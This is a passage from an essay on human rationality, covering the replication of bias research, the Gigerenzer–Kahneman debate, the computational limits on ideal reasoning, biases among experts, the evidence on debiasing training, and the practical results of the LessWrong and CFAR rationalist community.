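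Estimates of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task because the supply is limited, have also shrunk almost to nothing. The effect would give real people a handicap that Spock never seems to suffer. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their review of published studies found an average d of 0.62, but that another team got a figure close to zero after correcting for signs that small unsuccessful studies were missing. A test in 23 laboratories then failed to find the effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the test's main task, which involved complicated rules about the letter "e", left out the original version's first stage, in which people got into the habit of responding to every "e" before having to resist it.

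Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran a further test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. More than half the laboratories used a letter task, and this time everyone began by crossing out every "e". The researchers excluded 30% of the participants under rules they had set beforehand, and the resulting effect size (d) was 0.06, which could easily have been chance. With everybody included, it was 0.08 and statistically significant. Even if that figure is right, a rested person would outperform a depleted one only about 52% of the time.

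Published effects can shrink like this without any fraud. Suppose the true d is 0.2, and a researcher compares two groups of 25 people. Chance will typically move her result up or down by about 0.28, and the result will be statistically significant only if it is 0.57 or more. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate of this effect will be at least 2.8 times the true size.

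*Many Labs 2* (2018), a larger successor to the 2014 project, reports that 15 of 28 findings held up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 151 (55%) succeeded, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The claims came from fields as different as education and finance, so the 55% figure is not a success rate for bias research. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) warns that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to settle whether an effect is real.

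Recent repeats of classic bias experiments have done a little better. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, tested 17 problems about mental accounting, the habit of treating money as if it were in separate accounts. (Someone may cross town to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not to save the same amount on a $125 jacket.) With about 500 people per problem, they found support for 11 of the effects, mixed results for three and no support for three. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three experiments on how people avoid seeming wasteful, a tendency related to sunk cost. They found the original effect in two of the three, at about 60% and 40% of its original size.

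Most of the biases that matter for the comparison with fiction are therefore real, though often smaller than the first reports suggested. But an effect that replicates every time may still not be a mistake. In the new anchoring experiment, some people read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet. Both statements are true, and someone who knows little about mountains could sensibly take them as hints. This can't explain all anchoring, though, because people are also swayed by numbers that nobody could reasonably take as hints. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median estimate was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, it was 45%.

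### When the textbook answer may be wrong

Most bias researchers assume that the formal rules are the right standard. In *Rationality and Psychology*, Samuels and Stich (2004) describe an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug in which the textbook answer looks too narrow.

Gigerenzer and Hug gave people a firm's rule that anyone who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Four cards each gave one fact about a different employee: one had worked at the weekend, one had not, one had taken a day off and one had not. As in Wason's card puzzle, only two cards could reveal a broken rule, those of the employee who had worked and the employee who had not taken a day off. About 75% of the people who imagined themselves as employees chose those two, but more than 60% of those who imagined themselves as the employer chose the other two. The employers' choice was wrong by the logic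 of the puzzle, but it would catch anyone who had taken a day off without earning it, which is what an employer wants to do.

Gigerenzer thinks many supposed biases are like this, and part of his argument concerns the meaning of probability. Some statisticians define probability as how often something happens in the long run. On their view, an individual such as Linda either is a bank teller or isn't, so there is no correct probability for people to get wrong.

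He also argues that our minds evolved to learn from counts of events, which would explain why people do better on medical problems stated in counts. People also judge their own accuracy better when asked for a count. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people how sure they were of each answer in a quiz, their average confidence was about 15 percentage points too high. When asked how many of the 50 questions they had got right, the same people were almost exactly correct.

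His most constructive argument is that a crude shortcut can do very well in the right environment. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. In Chicago 62% answered correctly, and in Munich all of them did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they chose the city they recognised, which works because big cities are in the news more. The same shortcut would mislead somebody comparing Chernobyl with a much larger Ukrainian city she has never heard of. As Hahn says, whether a heuristic succeeds depends on the environment, so any defence of one has to describe the environment too.

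The take-the-best rule is cruder still. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person using it checks the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If the cities differ on that clue, the person ignores everything else. In 1999 Gigerenzer's group compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. On the cases used to set the methods up, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. When there are few examples, some of the patterns in them are due to chance, and a method that uses every clue fits those patterns too.

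Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that Gigerenzer was attacking a position they had never held. They said they had always called heuristics useful and had reported in 1983 that asking for counts reduces the conjunction fallacy. Asking for counts does not remove every error, however. In one of their experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and their average answer was 13.4. Others estimated how many would have "n" as their sixth letter, and their average was only 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

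They also refused to exempt beliefs about single events from the rules of probability, which seems right. If a doctor gives a patient a 40% chance of surviving for one year and a 60% chance of surviving for two, he has contradicted himself, whatever he takes probability to mean.

Drawing questions at random eliminated overconfidence in Gigerenzer's experiment with German cities, but it doesn't always do so. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky paired American states at random and asked people which state in each pair had the higher high-school graduation rate. People were right about half the time but expected to be right about two-thirds of the time.

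Gigerenzer answered in the same issue of the journal that "representativeness" was too vague to explain anything, because a researcher can apply it after the fact to almost any answer. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it doesn't change the finding that people make these errors.

Samuels and Stich think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. People can make systematic mistakes on many problems and do well on many others, and each side has concentrated on the problems that suit it. The evidence rules out only the extreme claims, that untrained people have only faulty shortcuts or that human rationality is nothing to worry about. This verdict is sensible, but it leaves open which kind of problem people meet more often. Answering that would require something like a random sample of everyday decisions, which no experiment described here has.

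### What the best reasoners answer

Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to settle the dispute by looking at differences between people. People who get one problem wrong tend to get others wrong too, which we would not expect if wrong answers were only slips of attention. And if the textbook answers were mistaken, the most able and careful thinkers would have no particular reason to give them. But Samuels and Stich report that the students who gave those answers typically had higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and on measures of how carefully people examine their own thinking. Those who avoided the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem scored about 80 points higher on the SAT than those who committed it.

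This is good evidence that most textbook answers are not arbitrary, but it is not proof, because clever students may be better at guessing what a psychologist wants to hear, and a majority of clever people can be wrong. Stanovich and West accepted that the same argument could count against a textbook answer. On a few problems, the cleverer students were no more likely to give the textbook answer, which made Stanovich and West more willing to question it.

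In 2008, however, they reported that cognitive ability made little difference to anchoring, framing or even the Linda problem when each person saw only one version of the question. People who see "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side can notice the trap, and clever people notice it more often, but this advantage disappears when there is nothing to compare. In life we mostly see one version, so intelligence may protect people less outside the laboratory than in it. It also does little to prevent myside bias.

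### Being rational and being reasonable

People may also depart from the textbook standard of rationality because they are aiming for something else, such as being reasonable. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked people to describe someone who behaves rationally and someone who behaves reasonably. People described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they were more likely to call the rational person logical and analytical and to say that he suppresses his emotions, a description that also fits Spock. They described the reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. They also expected the rational person to search every option for the best one, and the reasonable person to settle for one that was good enough.

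People expect rational and reasonable players to act differently in economic games. In a prisoner's dilemma, 51% of participants thought a rational person would betray the other player, while 22% thought a reasonable person would. When people imagined needing an agent in such games, they tended to prefer a rational one for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side. Grossmann and colleagues found the distinction among Pakistani bankers and street merchants as well as North Americans.

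Some of the gap between people and game theory could therefore come from people who understand the selfish choice but don't want to make it. Expected utility theory allows for such preferences. But thinking about reasonableness changed behaviour only slightly. People who had just recalled a time they acted reasonably offered a stranger $4.28 out of $10, while those who had recalled acting rationally offered $3.96.

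The distinction does not excuse mistakes about facts. For example, thinking that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is no kinder or fairer than judging the odds correctly.

Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* that people in English-speaking samples and a Chinese one saw both rationality and reasonableness as forms of careful thought, rather than equating reasonableness with following one's heart. Participants preferred rationality for well-defined tasks with clear rules, and reasonableness for messy ones where several values conflict. Commanding a stranded crew under attack is a messy task, and Boma and McCoy's complaints about Spock make more sense if they think he is treating it as a well-defined one.

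### What no finite mind can do

Even somebody who accepted the textbook completely could not live up to it, because the amount of work grows too fast. The ideal reasoner has a probability for every possible combination of facts. One yes-or-no fact has two possibilities, two facts have four combinations, and every further fact doubles the number. Suppose a detective wants to know which of 30 guests at a country house entered the library on the night of a murder. The full table has

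2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

entries, and reading one entry a second would take 34 years. To find the probability that the colonel went in, the detective would have to add up the half of the table in which he did.

Most facts have little to do with each other, so a better method is to store only the direct connections, as a Bayesian network does. If none of the 30 facts depends directly on more than three others, the detective needs at most 240 numbers, eight for each guest. This solves storage but not calculation. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. For problems of this kind, every known method that always gives the right answer can become impractically slow as the problem grows. Three years later Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that guaranteeing even a good approximation is just as hard in general. Many networks are easy, and computers handle large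 ones every day, but no known method is fast for all of them.

Keeping one's beliefs consistent is hard for the same reason. A detective might believe that either the butler or the cook did it, that the butler didn't, and that the cook didn't. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't, so it isn't enough to check beliefs in pairs. The obvious method is to check every way the beliefs could be true or false. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would need longer than the universe has existed to check 138 separate beliefs. Modern programs use much more efficient methods and can often check far larger sets, but again no known method is quick in every case.

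We can't blame people for failing to do what no finite mind could, but this defence applies less widely than it may seem to, because most of the problems in the experiments are tiny. Comparing two statements about Linda takes one step, and so does noticing that the number on a wheel has nothing to do with Africa.

### How much thought a decision deserves

Herbert Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, and each flat is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. If she takes the first one above 80, she will see five flats on average and end up with a quality of about 90. If she sees 99 flats and takes the best, she can expect a quality of about 99, if that flat is still available. Those nine extra points take about 94 more viewings. Simon thought that people adjust their standards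 as they go, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they aren't.

In this example, the best standard is exactly 80 if each viewing is as unpleasant as losing two points of quality. If a viewing is only as unpleasant as losing half a point, she should hold out for 90.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have turned this kind of calculation into a general approach called resource-rational analysis. Among the methods a mind could use, the best is the one with the highest value of

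expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Suppose you are choosing between two restaurants, and picking the better one is worth $10 to you. You decide by imagining how an evening might go. Each imagined evening has a 70% chance of pointing to the better restaurant, and you go with the majority. Each one takes 30 cents' worth of your time.

| Evenings imagined | Chance of choosing the better restaurant | Average value | Average value minus cost of thinking |
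|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (toss a coin) | 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | $7.00 | $6.70 |
| 3 | 78% | $7.84 | $6.94 |
| 5 | 84% | $8.37 | $6.87 |
| 9 | 90% | $9.01 | $6.31 |

The best number of evenings to imagine is three, even though you will then choose the worse restaurant 22% of the time. If the choice were worth $100, the best number would be 21, and if it were worth $1, it would be better to toss a coin. *One and Done?*, a 2014 paper by Edward Vul and colleagues, similarly argues that deciding on very few mental samples, often just one, can be the best policy when time is valuable.

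The approach also offers an explanation for anchoring. If people adjust their estimates in small steps, they should stop when another step would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth, which leaves the estimates too close to the anchor. It is harder to explain why a sensible person would start from a number on a wheel.

Savage's old worry applies here too, because working out how many evenings to imagine also takes time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and experience may have given us methods that come close to the best trade-off. They don't suppose that people calculate it, just as a cyclist doesn't solve equations to keep her balance.

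Critics object that anyone who can choose the cost of thinking can make any behaviour look optimal. In the restaurant example, the best policy is to imagine three evenings if each costs between 26 and 42 cents, to imagine one if each costs between 42 cents and $2, and to toss a coin if each costs more than $2. The same reasoning could even excuse the people who chose a pair of gambles that left them $10 worse off either way, since the money was imaginary and adding up the figures took effort.

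The objection is serious but not fatal, because researchers can measure the effort of thinking in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. If a person stops after imagining three evenings when the choice is worth $10, the theory predicts that she will imagine many more when it is worth $100. If she still stops after three, she is thinking too little by the theory's standard. An explanation deserves much less credit if researchers re-estimate the effort for every experiment.

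### What is left of the contrast with fiction

The failed replications barely change the comparison, because resisting the influence of flags or banknotes is not one of the fictional reasoner's special abilities. They do suggest that viewers should not picture ordinary people as swayed by every cue they encounter. The smaller framing effect also means that a character who ignored how others worded his options would have less of an advantage over us than the 1981 experiment implied.

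The dispute over the standard weakens the contrast more than the dispute over the experiments does. Some people who cooperate with a stranger may be pursuing another goal, and some who seem to misjudge Linda may be answering another question. But the students who missed their own deadlines failed by a standard they had set themselves, and recognizing that a railway cost 45% more than its planners predicted doesn't require a theory of probability.

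Because people can do only a limited amount of computation, the ideal reasoner is a poor standard for judging them. The same limits make Holmes seem less like a real person. He takes less than a second to conclude that Watson has been in Afghanistan. In that time, a real person could recall a few tanned men with stiff arms, and those examples would justify no more than asking Watson whether he had been abroad.

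## Why people who study rationality still fall short

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage went to Paris to present the axioms that became the standard account of rational choice. During a lunch break Maurice Allais showed him two pairs of gambles, now known from the Allais paradox, and asked him to choose one from each pair. Savage chose as many people do, and his choices violated one of the axioms he had come to defend.

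Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what he did next. Savage wrote that he still felt drawn to his first answers but had found a better way of looking at the gambles. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
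| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Savage had chosen A over B and D over C. But on tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so only the first eleven tickets matter. On those, A is identical to C, and B to D, so both choices depend on whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. Savage decided that he wouldn't, switched from D to C, and said he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for over $2,000 who is tempted to add a radio because the extra $93.85 seems trifling, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

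Savage's first answers were therefore a mistake by his own standard, but Allais rejected that standard. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, shows that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about what a "rational man" may choose, and that later economists turned them into a test of what real people do choose. Savage's table also plays down the fact that A pays on every ticket, which is what attracts most people to it. His axiom required only that the two answers match, so he could also have satisfied it by keeping D and switching from A to B.

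Researchers have since asked people whether they regard such choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people say which axioms they wanted to follow, showed them where their choices had broken those axioms, and let them change their minds about either. Many changed their choices to fit. But when Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data, they found this pattern for only two of the six axioms. One forbids preferences that go round in a circle, and the other says that adding a new option shouldn't change which of the old ones you prefer. They found no evidence that people saw violations of independence, the axiom at stake in Allais's gambles, as mistakes. (They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when somebody points to it.)

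Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested four axioms, including one very close to Savage's. Under that axiom, if two gambles share a payoff, making the same change to it in both shouldn't change which gamble you prefer. Of the roughly half of subjects the researchers could clearly classify, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose, meaning that they kept their choices on reflection and didn't endorse the axiom. This last group was only about a quarter of all subjects, but that is enough to make Savage's first answers a doubtful example of bad reasoning. His answers better illustrate how little a rule helps at the moment of choice, since he knew the axiom as well as anyone but didn't see that it applied until he had redescribed the gambles.

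### Researchers who made the errors they studied

Other cases are harder to excuse. Daniel Kahneman taught statistics, yet he noticed that he chose his own sample sizes by feel and often got results that made no sense. In 1971 he and Amos Tversky published a survey of 84 people at psychologists' professional meetings. They asked respondents to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further ten subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The typical answer was 85%.

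The right answer is a little under 50%, even if the first experiment measured the effect perfectly. Its result was 2.23 standard errors from zero. With half as many subjects, the same effect would average 1.58 standard errors (2.23 divided by the square root of 2), and the second result needed to reach about 1.65 to be significant. If the true effect was only half as large as it first appeared, the chance falls to about 20%. Kahneman later recalled that the respondents included the writers of two statistics textbooks. They could all have done this calculation, but they guessed instead, as if a small sample must resemble the population it came from.

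In 1976 Kahneman was leading a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take, and the estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum design, how long similar teams had taken. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that this team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which the schools never used.

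Kahneman's first estimate was forgivable. He and Tversky hadn't yet named the planning fallacy, and he later traced the distinction between the inside and outside views to that afternoon. But a colleague he trusted then gave him the right base rate, and neither he nor anyone else on the team acted on it.

Kahneman's mistake about priming is the most striking because he had documented the same mistake in a 1971 survey. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he told readers that they had no choice but to accept the main conclusions of priming research. In 2017 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and two colleagues argued on a blog that the studies in that chapter were too small to have succeeded so consistently. If each of ten studies has a 50% chance of finding an effect, all ten will find it only about one time in a thousand, so ten successes in a row suggest that failures are missing from the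 record. Kahneman, who noted the irony himself, replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect an effect reliably.

We know about some of these errors because Kahneman was unusually willing to describe them. A few stories aren't enough to show whether experts go wrong less often than other people, so we need experiments that compare the two groups.

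### Experts against everybody else

Ethicists spend a lot of time on imaginary dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept the first killing and condemn the second. A traditional principle, the doctrine of double effect, supports them by distinguishing harm you foresee from harm you use as a means.

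In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave dilemmas of this kind to several hundred people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to other academics and to people outside universities. The order of the dilemmas affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. People who first read about pushing the man, for example, tended to judge switching the trolley more harshly. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect.

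A change of opinion isn't always a fault, since reading one case before another can bring a relevant point to mind, but the philosophers already knew these cases. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects even among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and among those who claimed expertise on the issue. On a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, philosophers who knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them. Making participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't help either. The philosophers did no better than academics from other departments, even though this was their own subject. The participants were volunteers answering online, however, and philosophers might take more care over a journal article.

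Experts may fail to correct such errors partly because they can't see them. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. In one experiment, Stanford students rated themselves on good and bad qualities, and most put themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people tend to do this and asked the students whether it had affected their own ratings. About 63% said their ratings had been accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only 24% admitted that they might have flattered themselves.

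Pronin's later work suggests how this happens. We judge other people by what they do, but we judge ourselves by looking inward for signs of prejudice or self-interest. Most biases work without our noticing them, so we find nothing and conclude that we were objective. A careful person who looks harder will still find nothing, and may become more confident that they were objective.

If that is right, intelligence shouldn't help much, and Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that it didn't. They described several well-known biases to students and asked how prone to them they were, compared with other people. Students with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot as large as the others', if anything slightly larger. The researchers also tested the students on the biases themselves, which could have shown that clever people are right to think they are less biased than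 others. But students without the blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting that you are probably biased isn't enough to correct your estimates.

### From knowing a rule to using it

This puzzle shows what else has to happen. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? You can answer "yes", "no", or "impossible to tell".

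In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Keys compares how different groups did in *2015 Longitudinal Study*. In a 2002 study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 14% of participants got it right. So did 46% of LessWrong readers who took a survey in 2012, and 39% of people who attended reasoning workshops run by Keys's employer, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). More than half of the LessWrong readers still got it wrong, though they did far better than the participants in the 2002 study and some may have seen the puzzle before.

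People who get the puzzle wrong already know the rule that Anne is either married or not, and anyone told to consider both cases can finish it in seconds. Knowing about a bias gives a person only a rule like this. To use it unaided, they also have to notice that it applies, distrust an answer that already feels sensible, and have enough time and interest to work out another.

The philosopher John Broome makes a related complaint, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, that his fellow writers on rationality "seem to think that they have finished their job" once they have stated its requirements, as if anybody who believed in a requirement could reason her way to meeting it. Savage did satisfy his axiom, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that he didn't start from the thought that rationality demanded it. He thought about the tickets, and those thoughts led him to a choice that fitted the axiom.

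Suppose a woman who is buying a flat knows all about anchoring. To use invented numbers, she notices that the asking price is an anchor 30% of the times it matters. When she notices, she sets aside her first estimate 60% of the time, and in 70% of those cases she looks up the sale prices of similar flats. Her knowledge then improves about 13% of her estimates (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7). Learning to notice twice as often would double that figure, while another book about anchoring would add nothing because she already knows the rule. A failure to notice would also explain why clever people lose their advantage when they see only one version of a problem.

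Someone who completes every step can still correct by the wrong amount. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke pointed out in 1994 that people need to know the direction and size of a bias as well as that it exists. A person who has heard that people are overconfident might cut all her 90% estimates to 60%, including those that were already right.

Knowledge of biases can also do harm, because it gives people a new way to dismiss arguments they dislike. Almost any opponent will have looked at some favourable evidence or have something to gain, so someone who knows a list of biases can almost always find one to accuse him of. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about this in his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People". He drew on work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants showed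 myside bias, and those who knew most about politics showed the most. This evidence is indirect, because knowing about politics isn't the same as knowing about biases. But the bias blind spot makes the harm more likely, since people who have just learned about a bias will find it easier to see in others than in themselves.

### What training achieves

Kahneman was pessimistic about teaching people to do better. *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, a 2019 essay from the blog Putanumonit, describes an interview in which the writer Sam Harris asked him about one bias after another and how we could improve. Kahneman answered each time that we don't. The essay compares this to an imaginary world where people have forgotten that they can practise basketball. Scientists there measure how often people miss, declare that missing is human nature, and recommend larger hoops.

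Some evidence supports the analogy. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported how well graduate students applied statistical ideas to everyday problems. After two years, psychology students' scores had risen by about 70% and medical students' by about 25%, while law and chemistry students had hardly improved. Psychologists and doctors have to reason about messy evidence from people, and practice at that seems to carry over to everyday problems. In another study, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues telephoned students taking a statistics course and pretended to be doing a survey about sport. Students at the end of the course were more likely than those at the beginning to use chance to explain why a baseball player with a brilliant first season usually does worse in his second. Nobody had told them the call had anything to do with statistics, so they had noticed for themselves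 that the rule applied.

Researchers have tried to get results similar to those of a course or a degree in about an hour. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games and videos about six biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. Players investigated a mystery, made judgements along the way, and then learned which biases they had shown. The videos explained the same biases without personal feedback.

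| Training | Smallest reduction in bias straight afterwards | Smallest reduction two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

These are large gains for one session, and they lasted surprisingly well. But the percentages compare people's scores before and after training, on questions much like the ones they had practised. Someone who takes a test about confirmation bias weeks after a lesson on it has a strong hint about what to look for, so she doesn't have to notice on her own that the bias might be at work.

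Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed the hint in a study published in 2019. In the study, 290 graduate students at a French business school played one of the games and, as part of their normal coursework, decided whether a racing team should enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students who look only at the evidence in front of them tend to choose to race. Because of the timetable, some students did the case before the game and others after it, and nobody told them the two were connected. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race.

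This is the best evidence that a short lesson can change decisions when nothing reminds people of it. But it comes from one classroom exercise within weeks of the training, and the school's timetable, not random assignment, determined who played first. A student might also learn to ask for missing data in a business case but not think to do so when her own project is in trouble.

Reviews of the wider research reach more cautious conclusions. In 2021 Hans Korteling and colleagues searched for studies testing whether debiasing lasts or transfers to new situations, and found only a dozen adequate ones. Most showed that some benefit remained after at least two weeks, and games worked better than videos. Only one tested transfer. The reviewers concluded that nobody had shown that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. In 2025 Swaryandini and colleagues pooled dozens of randomised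 trials of teaching students to avoid biases and found an average effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore an untrained one about 57% of the time.

Practice with quick feedback produces larger gains on narrow skills such as calibration. Another option is to change the procedure instead of the person. A laboratory that doesn't tell its fingerprint examiners what the police suspect protects all of them from confirmation bias, including those who have never heard of it. A transport ministry that requires planners to check the costs of past railways doesn't have to rely on them to remember. In both cases, someone identified the problem in advance, so the staff don't have to notice it each time. If a publisher had required Kahneman's team to ask Fox before starting, the team might have chosen a shorter book.

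### The rationalist community

If long and enthusiastic study of biases made people much more effective, we would expect to see the effect among the self-described rationalists who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong from 2009 onwards. Some of them hoped at first for remarkable results.

Scott Alexander, who was one of them, argued that year in *Extreme Rationality* that intelligent, scientifically literate people were getting little additional practical benefit from formal study of biases and probability, though he thought ordinary good sense was very valuable. When another member asked people to list what they had gained, few replied, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Alexander said he had gained a lot of clarity but could think of almost no worldly benefit. He guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success was "closer to 0.1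 than to 1". At a correlation of 0.1, someone better trained than 84% of people could expect to be more successful than about 54% of them.

He gave several reasons. Most people are already fairly sensible about matters that affect them directly, such as their jobs, and save their wilder beliefs for politics and religion. Many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning, so a champion pool player wouldn't improve by using more calculus. Success also depends on many other things, including height and hairstyle. But he thought the main obstacle was weakness of will. A person who has found the better answer still has to act on it, and if people already make better decisions than they carry out, improving the decisions won't help much. He wrote the essay itself after concluding that he ought to be studying instead.

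One commenter replied that some bad decisions take very little willpower to fix. For example, people spend years training for a better-paid career without taking an afternoon to look up how many trainees get a job in it or what the average job pays.

*No Really, Why Aren’t Rationalists Winning?* (2018) reported that Alexander still agreed with everything in his essay. The post blamed a lack of practical skills, such as managing time and dealing with people, and said that if rationalists were as good at finding the truth as they believed, they ought to be dominating prediction markets. A commenter replied that superforecasters were disproportionately readers of Alexander's blog. That may be true, but the commenter had interviewed only four of them, and people who like forecasting may be drawn to such a blog without learning the skill there. In his own comment, Alexander went further than he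 had in 2009. He thought rationalists had been wrong to focus on individual success at all, because a group devoted to self-help starts to accept whatever seems to work, and some members were already recommending chakras. In *The Craft And The Codex*, he described a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made less progress on the art of rationality itself than on anything else.

*Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* makes the best case against Alexander. It uses a survey of his readers to compare the incomes of those who came from LessWrong with those of other respondents. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income was −0.01, and hypothetically raising every rationalist's income by 25% increased it only to 0.02. A gain that would delight any individual would therefore barely show up in the survey, and reaching a correlation of 0.1, which Alexander had offered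 as a modest figure, would require tripling the rationalists' incomes. The essay suggests that people might improve by 3% a year, which compounds to about 27% after eight years and nearly triples the original level after 37.

The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that the survey can't rule out a useful benefit, but it provides no evidence that the benefit exists. The comparison group also read a blog full of the same ideas, so even a perfect survey of this kind would have measured only the difference between more and less exposure to them.

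How well the LessWrong community seems to have done depends on what one expected of it. Someone first mentioned Bitcoin on the site in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. In the same survey, 15% of the readers who had come from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because it had more or less reached the right conclusion but most members did nothing about it. The essay gives it an A because it estimates that at most 1% of Americans had made $1,000 this way. But a community with many young programmers would probably have bought more Bitcoin than the average American even if its members had never learned Bayes' rule.

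### What happened at CFAR

CFAR, which began running workshops in 2012, collected better data than this. Keys surveyed people shortly before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. 135 of the 196 people who filled in the first survey also filled in the second.

| Measure | Change after a year, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
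| Satisfaction with work | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (could easily be chance) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by more than chance would explain, so the participants' lives, or how they described them, had probably changed. The two largest changes are among the least convincing. As Keys acknowledges, the workshops taught people that they should plan for obstacles and make use of their emotions, so participants may have learned which answers were desirable.

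The survey provides almost no evidence on whether the workshop reduced biases. To stop people remembering the questions, Keys gave each bias question to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which left too few answers to draw firm conclusions. The group showed no clear bias on calibration, anchoring or framing before the workshop, so there was nothing to reduce. On the puzzle about Jack and Anne, 34% were right before the workshop and 43% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

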